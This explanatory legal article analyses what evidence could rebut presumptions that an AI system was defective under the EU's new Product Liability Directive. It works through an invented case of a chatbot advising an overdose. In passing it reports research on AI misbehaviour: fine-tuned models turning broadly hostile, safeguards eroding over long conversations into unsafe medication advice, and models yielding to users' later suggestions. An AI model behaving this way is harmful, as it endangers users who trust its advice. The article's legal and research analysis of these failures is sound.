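# What evidence could rebut a presumption that an AI system was defective

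## What is presumed, and why AI behaviour is hard to account for

Product liability law lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer whose defective product injured them. Normally the claimant has to prove the defect. Under a presumption of defectiveness, once the claimant has shown certain other facts, the court treats the product as defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and brings AI systems under presumptions of this kind. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. No court has yet applied its presumptions, so any account of what evidence could rebut them has to rely on the legal text, cases about other products and technical research on AI.

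Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, so a developer who took all reasonable care can still be liable. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Evidence of careful work therefore helps the developer mainly where it shows something about the system itself.

### Burden of proof, presumption and rebuttal

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a fact in doubt. In a civil lawsuit, it usually falls on the person who sues. The State Bar of Michigan's *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* gives the traditional reasoning that whoever sues disturbs the existing state of affairs, and that whoever alleges a fact should suffer the consequences of failing to prove it. Lawyers divide the burden into the burden of production, which is the duty to bring some evidence on a point, and the burden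 of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the court of it.

Under the directive, the claimant starts with the burden of proving the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. A presumption lets the court infer the defect or the causal link from other facts, called the trigger, that the claimant can prove more easily. In one of the legislators' examples, a glass bottle explodes in ordinary use. The claimant has to show the explosion but does not have to find the flaw in the glass. The manufacturer may then rebut the presumption (defeat it with evidence), for instance by showing that someone had cracked the bottle that morning.

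How much evidence a rebuttal takes depends on the court. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, note that legal systems describe and treat the burden differently. Under the traditional American rule, known as the "bursting bubble", a presumption shifts only the burden of production. Once the opponent produces contradicting evidence, the case continues as if the presumption had never existed, according to Sources of Proof's *Section 2.6 Thayer or “Bursting Bubble” Approach* (2014). A developer under that rule might need little more than a credible expert report. If a presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, the developer has to convince the court that the system was safe, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The directive gives defendants a right to rebut but does not state how convincing the rebuttal must be.

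The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explains the shift in its recitals, the numbered reasons at the front of the law, which say that claimants are often at a significant disadvantage because manufacturers know far more about how they made a product and how it works. The recitals list machine learning among the things that can make proof excessively difficult, along with any causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The directive does not fully reverse the burden of proof, though, because a claimant who relies on such difficulties still has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Tran (2026) argues more broadly in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability law developed around fairly stable technologies and traceable chains of cause, and that opaque systems that adapt and behave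 in unplanned ways leave claimants at a persistent disadvantage over evidence.

All this assumes that the developer knows more than the claimant. It clearly has more of the records, since it holds the test results, the training data and the model, but it has less of an advantage in knowing what caused the system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes developers that have incentives to keep important information proprietary and models whose inner workings remain poorly understood. A developer can therefore hold every relevant document and still be unable to explain why its model gave a particular answer.

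### Why a model can do what no engineer chose

Engineers write the rules that conventional software follows. If a pharmacy program recommends the wrong dose, someone can usually find the instruction responsible in the code, read it and identify who wrote it.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, has no such line. Its behaviour depends on weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between the units of a large network. In pre-training, an algorithm sets these numbers, rather than developers choosing each one. It runs through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model gets something wrong. Post-training then refines the weights using selected examples, rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat interface and, often, filters that block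 harmful content. Engineers choose the data, the rewards and the filters, but each answer depends on all of these combined with the conversation so far, and identical inputs can produce different outputs.

AI systems can show emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed or intended and which arises from training or use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Months later, its staff traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The reward meant to encourage a playful style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, probably in part because the company reused model-written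 text as training material. By the time staff found the cause, the next model was already in training, and it had the same habit.

Both sides of a lawsuit could use this story. A claimant would stress that the developer did find the cause, using records that no outsider has. A developer would answer that the search took months, that no drop in test scores had given warning, and that the investigators had a very large number of goblin mentions to count. A case about one dangerous answer in one conversation would give investigators much less evidence.

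Emergent behaviour can also be harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, while none of the original model's were. The effect did not appear when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or when the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for the flaws. Other teams have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice.

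*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the reason such narrow training has such broad effects is still contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers. The experimenters used bad data on purpose, so their results do not show that a commercial product has gone wrong in the same way. But given these results, a developer cannot show that an update left its system's medical answers unaffected just by pointing out that the update concerned something else.

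### The medicine case

In an invented case, a developer releases an assistant app in March 2027. In the 64th exchange of a long conversation, the app recommends that a 71-year-old user double the dose of a heart medicine. The user does so and ends up in hospital. Before release, the developer had run 3,000 short test conversations about medicines, and none produced a dangerous answer. The app handles 2 million conversations about medicines a month, or about 667 for every one in the test.

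The release date brings the app under the new directive. The user has a copy of the conversation and the hospital's records. Only the developer has the weights, the training data, the test results and any server logs. If the user's lawyers establish a trigger and the court presumes a defect, the developer will first turn to the 3,000 clean tests. The obvious reply is that the tests were short.

Evidence supports that reply. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Jamil and Schmitt (2026) measured something similar for medicines in *TAF-MED*, using 500 scripted scenarios with eight models. In each scenario, the user described a serious condition, announced a plan to treat it without a doctor, asked for help with medication and then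 followed up twice. Unsafe answers rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later turned unsafe, with rates for individual models ranging from 24.4% to 96.2%.

The tests ran for only three turns, far fewer than 64, and the researchers used models without the extra instructions that a finished app would normally carry. Still, a safe first answer did not reliably predict safe later ones. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, found a related weakness in tests aimed at healthcare. Models that had at first declined to pick an answer sometimes accepted a later suggestion at nearly the same rate, up to 50%, whether it was right or wrong.

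Developers have been working on the problem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to address risks that build up over time, so the app in the invented case may well be better than the models in these studies. But such failures are still hard to test for. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks had exposed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations missed, and conceded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

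### How much a piece of evidence proves

The probative value of evidence is how much it should change a court's view of a disputed fact. One way to measure it is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the fact is true divided by its probability if the fact is false. Pandya (2025), in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, uses the example of a man who sues his roommate for shooting him. Suppose that someone in the home kept a gun in 80% of cases where a household member fired the shot, and in 9.6% of cases where an outsider did. The ratio is 80 divided by 9.6, or about 8.3. If the chance that a household member fired the shot was 15% beforehand, proof that someone in the home kept a gun raises it to about 59%. If the ratio were 1, the evidence would be equally probable either way and should not change the court's view.

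Under the updating rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a clean test report on the medicine app would appear 95% of the time if the app is safe. How often it would appear if the app is defective depends on who ran the tests. Without writing anything false, a selective developer might try only short conversations, or rerun a failed batch after a small fix and report the second run. Manipulability is how easily the party producing the evidence could have made it look favourable whatever the truth. Greater manipulability raises the probability of a clean report if the app is defective, which is the denominator of the ratio.

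Suppose a selective developer could produce a clean report for a defective app 60% of the time, while an independent tester who fixed the test plan in advance would do so only 10% of the time. Suppose also that the court puts the chance of a defect at 60% before seeing the report. The table applies these figures to 1,000 imaginary apps, 400 safe and 600 defective.

| | Selective developer | Independent tester, plan fixed in advance |
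|---|---|---|
| Safe apps with a clean report | 380 of 400 | 380 of 400 |
| Defective apps with a clean report | 360 of 600 | 60 of 600 |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of safety | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| Chance that an app with a clean report is safe | about 51% (380 of 740) | about 86% (380 of 440) |

The chance that the system was safe was 40% before the report. The selective developer's report raises it to about 51%, and the independent tester's identical-looking report raises it to 86%.

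The 51% is also sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If the selective developer could get a clean report from a defective app 64% of the time instead of 60%, the chance that the app is safe would drop just below half, and nobody can estimate such a figure to within four points. A claimant who obtains the same developer's failed tests has much stronger evidence than the developer who publishes its successful ones. On these numbers, an unfavourable report would appear 40% of the time if the app were defective and 5% of the time if it were safe. That ratio of 8 to 1 would raise the chance of a defect from 60% to 92%.

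Ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent. In the Collins case, a Californian robbery trial that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a mathematician multiplied the probabilities of features such as a beard and a moustache and arrived at 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too. A court could make the same mistake if a developer offered a test report and then a safety publication that repeats the same 3,000 conversations. The second document adds no evidence, but counting the selective developer's report twice would seem to raise the chance of safety to 63%.

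Courts do not calculate this way, and all the figures for the medicine app are illustrative. Only a minority of legal scholars think probability theory should govern legal proof. Pandya notes that American jury instructions mostly put the standard of proof in words such as "more likely than not". The European Union's legislators observed that national standards often require a high degree of probability, which 51% would hardly satisfy.

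*The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a deeper objection, which is that nobody has the numbers for most evidence, and the numbers change depending on which group of cases is counted. For the medicine app, that group could be all conversations about medicines, only long ones, or only long ones with older patients who take heart drugs. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo would instead have the court ask which side's explanation the evidence supports better, though they accept that formal models can be useful. Here a judge would compare two explanations, a safe app that gave one freak answer and an app whose safeguards wear down over a long conversation. One would expect either app to pass three thousand short tests, so those results do little to support one explanation over the other.

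## Working out which presumption applies and what defeats it

The user of the medicine app could ask a court to presume a defect on several grounds, and the evidence the developer needs depends on which one the court accepts. Test results showing that dangerous answers are rare may help against one ground but not another. Article 10 of the new Product Liability Directive contains five presumptions. The developer can dispute that the conditions for any of them are met, and if it succeeds, the claimant must prove the case in the ordinary way. Alternatively, the developer can leave the conditions undisputed and rebut the presumed fact.

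### The five presumptions in Article 10

Disclosure usually comes first. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the developer to hand over relevant evidence at its disposal. A copy of the conversation and the hospital's records would probably be enough to make the claim plausible. According to the European Union's recitals, the order can also cover documents that the developer has to create by compiling or classifying what it holds. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the app was defective.

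The developer can object that the request is disproportionate, that the records are irrelevant or that it does not have them. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection, because the court can order disclosure while blacking out passages or limiting who reads the documents and who attends the hearing. Germany's national chamber of commerce, in DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), objected that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and asked for stronger protection of business secrets.

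In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an expert opinion for the German parliament on the bill that implements the directive, the law professor Gerhard Wagner points out that claimants get no right to disclosure before they sue and none against third parties. If an app runs on another company's model, a user who sues only the app's maker may never see the other company's training records.

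This presumption is awkward to rebut because the developer has to prove that the app was safe while withholding other evidence on the same subject, and a judge will reasonably suspect that the withheld evidence is worse. The directive does not settle whether late disclosure cancels the presumption. Developers can also use Article 9 themselves to ask for the user's medical history or the full conversation, if they show why they need it. The full conversation may matter if the user produced only the last few messages.

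The presumption for breach of a safety rule applies when the claimant shows that the product violates a mandatory requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred. A duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine is not meant to prevent overdoses, so breaching it should not trigger the presumption in the medicine case. Under the recitals, the lack of a legally required logging function counts as a relevant breach.

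Wagner identifies a contradiction between Articles 7 and 10 that could decide cases. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, but under Article 10, a court that finds such a breach only presumes a defect. If the breach is itself the defect, evidence that the app was safe in practice is irrelevant, and the developer has to deny the breach or argue that the rule guards against something else. The German drafters copied the contradiction into their bill, which Wagner considers sensible because only the EU's Court of Justice can resolve it.

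The legislators' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, where nobody seriously disputes that something was wrong with the product. An app's advice to double a dose of heart medicine is harder to classify, because the app answered in confident prose as it always does, and doctors do sometimes double a dose. If it takes a cardiologist to spot the mistake, the developer can argue that the malfunction was not obvious. The claimant has a stronger case if the app recommended more than the maximum dose printed on the leaflet.

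The malfunction must also have occurred during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. Under the recitals, reasonably foreseeable use includes lawful and readily predictable behaviour, and even misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A developer would struggle to argue that 64 exchanges were unforeseeable.

A separate presumption deals with causation. Once it "has been established" that the product is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under the recitals, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases, and few so far involve AI. It is also unclear whether a defect that the court has only presumed counts as established. If it does, a developer that withheld a log file could be held fully liable without the claimant proving either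 the defect or its role in the harm. The developer could argue that "established" means proved, and that reading fits the words at least as well.

The fifth presumption is the most obviously written with AI in mind. It applies where, despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, and shows that the disputed element is likely. The claimant must argue that these difficulties exist but does not have to prove them. In a case about an AI system, the claimant does not have to explain the system's specific characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish.

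The developer may contest the claim that proof is excessively difficult, and the best way to do so is to make proof easier. It could give the claimant's expert organised records and a means of rerunning the conversation on the original model, though this would also help the claimant build a case. It would not always work, because a model that the developer's own engineers cannot explain would remain difficult for the claimant's expert too.

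| Trigger | Contesting the trigger | Rebutting the presumed fact |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Show that the request was disproportionate, that the evidence is irrelevant or that the developer does not have it | Prove that the app was safe, with evidence strong enough to overcome the suspicion that missing records create |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement | Show compliance, or show that the requirement did not yet apply or guards against another risk | Prove that the app was safe despite the breach, unless the breach is itself a defect |
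| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Show that the answer was defensible medical advice, that its flaw was not obvious or that the use was unforeseeable | Prove that the incident had a cause other than a defect, such as tampering with the user's copy |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Show that nobody has established the defect, or that such defects rarely cause such damage | Prove that something else caused the harm, such as an earlier change of dose on a doctor's orders |
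| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Give the claimant usable access to the evidence, or show that the defect or causal link is unlikely | Prove that the app was safe or that something else caused the harm |

### How convincing the rebuttal must be

Article 10(5) of the European Union's directive gives the defendant the right to rebut any of these presumptions but does not specify what a rebuttal requires. The recitals leave the claimant's standard of proof to national law, so national law will presumably set the standard for rebuttal too. The same test report could therefore be enough to rebut a presumption in one member state but not in another.

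Under section 292 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, a party facing a statutory presumption may bring "proof of the contrary". German courts require full proof, so the developer has to convince the judge that the presumed fact is untrue. Merely raising doubt about it is not enough. The judge does not need absolute certainty, but must be certain enough for practical purposes to put doubts aside.

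Under the weaker German device of prima facie evidence, a judge infers the usual cause from a typical course of events. To defeat that inference, the other side only has to make the judge doubt it by showing a serious possibility that events took an unusual course, for example because a faulty update had corrupted the app that morning. Developers would much prefer that rule, and the German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), may help them argue for it. The heading of section 20 refers to both statutory presumptions and "Annahmen" (assumptions). A lawyer could argue that the two words call for different kinds of rebuttal, though a heading is weak support.

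Whether a report is enough to rebut the presumption depends on the standard of proof. In the illustrative figures for the medicine app, the app was 86% likely to be safe given the independent tester's clean report, and 51% likely given the selective developer's. Irish civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so either report might be enough there, though the developer's only barely. In Germany, 51% would fail, and a judge could easily find 86% unconvincing too.

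The same reports help the developer more if it uses them before the court presumes a defect. To trigger the fifth presumption, the claimant has to show that a defect is likely. With the independent report in evidence, the chance of a defect is 14%, so the presumption should not apply in any member state. A developer in Germany should therefore use its best evidence to contest the trigger, because the same evidence may be too weak once the court has presumed a defect. This works only where the trigger depends on likelihood. If the trigger is that the developer withheld documents, proving that a defect was improbable does not help contest it.

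The Court of Justice set some limits on presumptions in *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15), a French case decided in 2017 under the old directive. A man had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a course of hepatitis B vaccinations, and medical research neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. The court allowed national judges to infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short interval before the symptoms, the absence of the disease in the family and the number of similar reports. It did not allow a rule under which certain facts chosen in advance would always prove the link. Judges also had to weigh the producer's evidence and decide whether the product was still the most plausible explanation.

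The old directive had no presumptions, so the judgment does not weaken those that legislators have since written into Article 10. A developer can rely on the judgment when a judge wants to go further than Article 10, for instance by treating every harmful answer late in a long conversation as proof of a defect. It also supports the argument that a right to rebut must be usable in practice. If a national court demanded that a developer explain every computation behind an answer, which nobody can currently do for a large model, no rebuttal could succeed.

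### Defences that the recitals rule out

Under Recital 32, whoever builds a product that can start to act in unforeseen ways stays liable if those actions hurt someone. This rule addresses an AI developer's most natural defence, that nobody programmed or expected the behaviour. It rests on people's legitimate expectation that software will be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. Article 7 accordingly lists the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features among the circumstances a court must consider.

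Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind courts in the way that articles do. Article 7 still requires a defect, even though recital 32, read literally, would make a developer liable for every harm that follows from unexpected behaviour. The developer of the medicine app may therefore still argue that the public is entitled to expect very few dangerous answers, but is not entitled to expect none. The developer is unlikely to succeed by arguing that this particular answer surprised its engineers.

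Under recital 31, a warning or other information is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A line under the chat window advising users to check with a doctor is therefore weak rebuttal evidence. Article 7 makes a product's presentation relevant, but this can hurt the manufacturer as well as help it, since an app sold as a health companion invites more trust than one sold for writing birthday cards.

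The required level of safety is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so it does not matter whether a particular user was unusually trusting or had read the small print. But the specific needs of the intended users do count, so an app meant for older heart patients will face stricter expectations than a general assistant.

Under Recital 30, a court may find a product defective without establishing its actual defect if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The idea goes back to a 2015 judgment about pacemakers. Every user of a given model version runs the same weights, so a version looks much like a production series. If courts accept the comparison, one lost lawsuit could settle the question of defect for later claimants, unless the developer shows that those claimants used a different version or had different safeguards.

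Some of the rules favour developers. Releasing a better version or an update does not by itself show that the earlier version was defective, so the developer of the medicine app can repair its safeguards after the accident without conceding the case. The court takes a product recall into account, but a recall does not create a presumption.

The developer must, however, defend the app over a longer period than a kettle maker would. The app remains within the developer's control as long as the developer can supply updates, and the court looks at safety up to the moment that control ends. Proof that the app was safe at its release in March 2027 may not answer a complaint about an update in June. The developer also cannot rely on the defence that a defect arose after release if the cause is software still within its control.

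### Whether wrong advice counts as a product defect

In the medicine case, the developer could argue that the harm came from information rather than a product, which could end the lawsuit before the court reaches Article 10. Under Recital 13, AI systems are products but information is not, and product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Wagner concludes that the new law does not make a chatbot's maker liable for grossly wrong medical advice, even when the advice damages someone's health.

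Wagner relies on the *Krone* judgment of 2021, in which the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that this advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Wagner also argues, as a matter of principle, that judges cannot properly weigh freedom of information by asking whether a product is defective.

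The argument can be challenged. Wagner concedes that the *Krone* court relied on the distinction between products and services, which the new directive has partly abandoned. A newspaper column is the same for every reader, whereas the app produced its answer by running software on one patient's messages, and recital 13 states that software can cause damage "through its execution". It would also be odd for the directive to include AI systems by name but exclude the output of the best-known kind.

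Much may depend on how the claimant describes the defect. "The app gave wrong advice" sounds like a complaint about information, whereas "the app's safeguards stop working in long conversations" describes a fault in the software and fits the evidence better. A developer should raise Wagner's point but also prepare another defence.

The directive also limits the kinds of damage that people can recover for. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Someone who loses money, privacy or a job because of an AI system's output has no claim under the directive for that loss alone, though other laws may help. Only natural persons can be the injured party.

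The user in the medicine case could claim medical costs and lost income. Compensation for pain depends on national law. Under Article 13, the developer cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm, but the court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault. The developer would argue that the user was at fault if a doctor had told the user the day before not to change the dose.

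### The rules in force in December 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, matters here because breaching a mandatory safety requirement can trigger a presumption. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Further duties, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, started on 2 August 2026. The detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as risk management, accuracy and record-keeping, had been due to start on the same date.

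The Digital Omnibus package changed that, as the title of Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Verordnung* (2026) indicates. It postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Neither set of requirements will apply when the medicine app is released in March 2027. The claimant would have to find a breach of another law, perhaps the General Product Safety Regulation, which the directive's recitals mention, or medical device law if the app counts as a medical device.

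The postponement thus temporarily removes what would have been the easiest route to a presumption, but it does little to help the developer show that the app was not defective. Even if the app complied with the rules in force, a court can still find that the public was entitled to expect more.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany was on time. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, announced in October that the Bundestag had passed the law, which covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria was late. Its draft was open for comment until 12 November, and no government bill had reached parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

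Delay matters to claimants because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. A claimant in a state without a transposing law could sue under the old law and ask the court to read it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. Austria's existing statute might leave little room for that, since it defines a product as a movable physical thing. Before arguing about any presumption, both sides should check which national law applies and what was in force on the day the app came onto the market.

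### The proposal for England and Wales

The directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, where the claimant must still prove the defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reform for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission notes that the few reported cases under the Act suggest claimants may face significant hurdles in proving defect and causation, particularly in complex technical cases.

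The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes to count AI systems as products however they are supplied, and to introduce a rebuttable presumption of defect together with a "risk-sharing mechanism" in cases of exceptional evidential difficulty. The directive uses "excessive" rather than "exceptional". If English judges treated "exceptional" as the stricter test, they would apply the presumption in fewer cases, and an ordinary dispute over a chatbot might not qualify merely because neural networks are hard to interpret.

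Article 10 has no risk-sharing mechanism, so the developer either defeats the presumption or does not. If such a mechanism divided the loss according to the remaining doubt, a developer whose evidence left the court 51% sure that the app was safe would pay roughly half the damages, and better evidence would steadily reduce that share. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the same developer would have a strong incentive to spend money on the last few percentage points needed to defeat the presumption. The proposals are provisional, and the Commission would keep the existing defences, updated for digital products.

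The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, though these businesses are often less able to identify the risks. The EU's directive addresses part of this problem, because under Article 15 no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

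### Inferences and presumptions in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and its closest equivalent to the EU's presumption for obvious malfunction is the malfunction doctrine. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that many state courts follow, allows a jury to infer a defect without proof of exactly what was wrong. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes.

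In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a family blamed a fatal kitchen fire on their refrigerator, while the defendants blamed grease on the stove. The family could not identify a specific defect, but their experts gave reasons for ruling out the stove. New York's highest court held that this was enough to send the case to a jury.

A federal judge extended the approach to software in 2013, in a case under Georgia law about a Toyota Camry that had allegedly accelerated by itself. The driver's experts found weaknesses in the car's software but could not identify a bug that had opened the throttle. The judge still allowed the claim to proceed. An AI developer probably would not win in such a court just because nobody can find the faulty weights.

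The jury in such a case may infer a defect but does not have to. The developer can offer another explanation, challenge the claimant's reasons for ruling out other causes, or argue that the incident is not of the kind that defects ordinarily cause. The last argument is stronger for AI than for refrigerators, because refrigerators almost never catch fire unless something is wrong with them, whereas language models make mistakes even when they are built as well as anyone knows how to build them.

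When an American court applies a true presumption, its force varies. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence. But under Rule 302, state law governs the effect of a presumption on a claim that arises under state law, as most product claims do. California's Evidence Code includes some presumptions that shift only the burden of producing evidence and others that shift the burden of proof as well.

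California also has a rule on design defects that is tougher on defendants than anything in Rule 301. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader used on a slope, the state's supreme court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court made clear that it was shifting the burden of proof itself. A developer facing that rule would need evidence of how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost. Passed safety tests would provide only part of that evidence.

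A newer Californian law removes one defence but does not change the burden of proof. AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The effect resembles that of recital 32 of the EU directive, since a developer cannot disclaim responsibility for what its system does but can still argue that the system did not cause the damage.

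American courts also disagree about what counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the main product claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not about the ideas and expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claims never went to a jury.

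The Florida judge's distinction is close to the one that matters for Wagner's argument in Germany. In both countries, a claimant has a stronger case when complaining about missing age checks or failing safeguards than about a sentence the system produced. US courts also disagree about what counts as a product. Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, notes in an abstract carried by Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) that courts classified the same online gambling app as a product in one state but not in another.

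Several senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to deter cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Such liability would create new grounds to sue, but it would not by itself shift the burden of proof from the claimant to the developer.

### Whether an AI-caused harm is itself a malfunction

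On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament bluntly made the political case for easing the claimant's burden. They were debating a separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025. Wagner explains that the directive would have added rights to evidence, and presumptions of causation linked to them, to ordinary national tort claims, including some for damage that product liability does not cover.

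In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the AI liability proposal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable for. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because Kokalari had led the Parliament's work on the package that postponed a core part of the Act. Wagner, who is unsympathetic to the AI industry's complaints about the new product law, also thinks the Commission was right to drop the liability proposal.

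The charger comparison assumes that harm shows a malfunction. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that harm from AI often does not. The American *Restatement* defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when its sensors register certain physical triggers, so an airbag that met that specification did not malfunction, even if a passenger was hurt. Developers tend to write AI safety goals as outcomes to avoid, such as "do not crash". Every crash then counts as a malfunction, however good the design. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" because it makes a company strictly liable for any harm that its safeguards were meant to prevent but did not.

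If the medicine app's developer added a filter against dangerous doses, every dangerous dose it missed would count as a malfunction, while a competitor without a filter could say that its app had worked as intended. Geistfeld would instead have courts ask whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning of its inherent dangers, so one bad answer would not be enough to count as a malfunction.

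Geistfeld is right that a single failure is weak evidence about a system that answers 2 million medicine questions a month. But applying the proposed test, whether the app was more dangerous than people expect, requires knowing how often it fails. The developer has most of that data, which is the difficulty presumptions exist to solve. The weight Geistfeld gives to warnings also fits badly with EU law, where no warning can make a defective product safe.

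The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Article 10 never presumes a defect from harm alone. Each presumption of defect also requires something else, such as a refusal to disclose, a breach of a safety rule or a showing that a defect is likely. Geistfeld's objection applies strongly if a court stretches "obvious malfunction" to cover every harmful answer, but hardly at all if the court presumes a defect because a developer withheld its records.

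Duffourc instead proposes a new category of "risk management defects". Product law traditionally looks for a fault in a product's fixed condition, but AI products "behave", and courts can hold only people to standards of behaviour. Adopting the new category could change what a defence file needs to contain, because records of how a developer found, ranked and reduced dangers would bear directly on whether the product was defective. Under the directive, those records help only so far as they show how safe the app actually was.

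## Reconstructing the incident from logs and version records

The parties to the medicine case have to establish what the app did before they can argue about whether it was defective. The user's copy of the conversation shows the advice to double the dose, but not which version of the model produced it, what instructions the developer had given the model, or whether a safety filter checked the answer before it appeared. Both sides have to get those details from the developer's logs, the files where its software records events as they happen.

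The logs could help either side. They might show that the user had altered a screenshot, or had told the app early on that a cardiologist had ordered the higher dose. Or they might show that a filter flagged the answer and the app displayed it anyway.

### The records behind one answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A full reconstruction needs a record of everything that could have affected those probabilities or the choice, and of whatever the app did to the text afterwards.

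| Record | A question it could settle in the medicine case |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, with times and any deleted or regenerated answers | Did the user mention a doctor's order in an earlier message? |
| Hidden instructions, which the developer adds to the user's messages | Had the developer told the model to refuse questions about doses? |
| Model version, meaning the exact weights in use | Did the answer come from the March release or a later update? |
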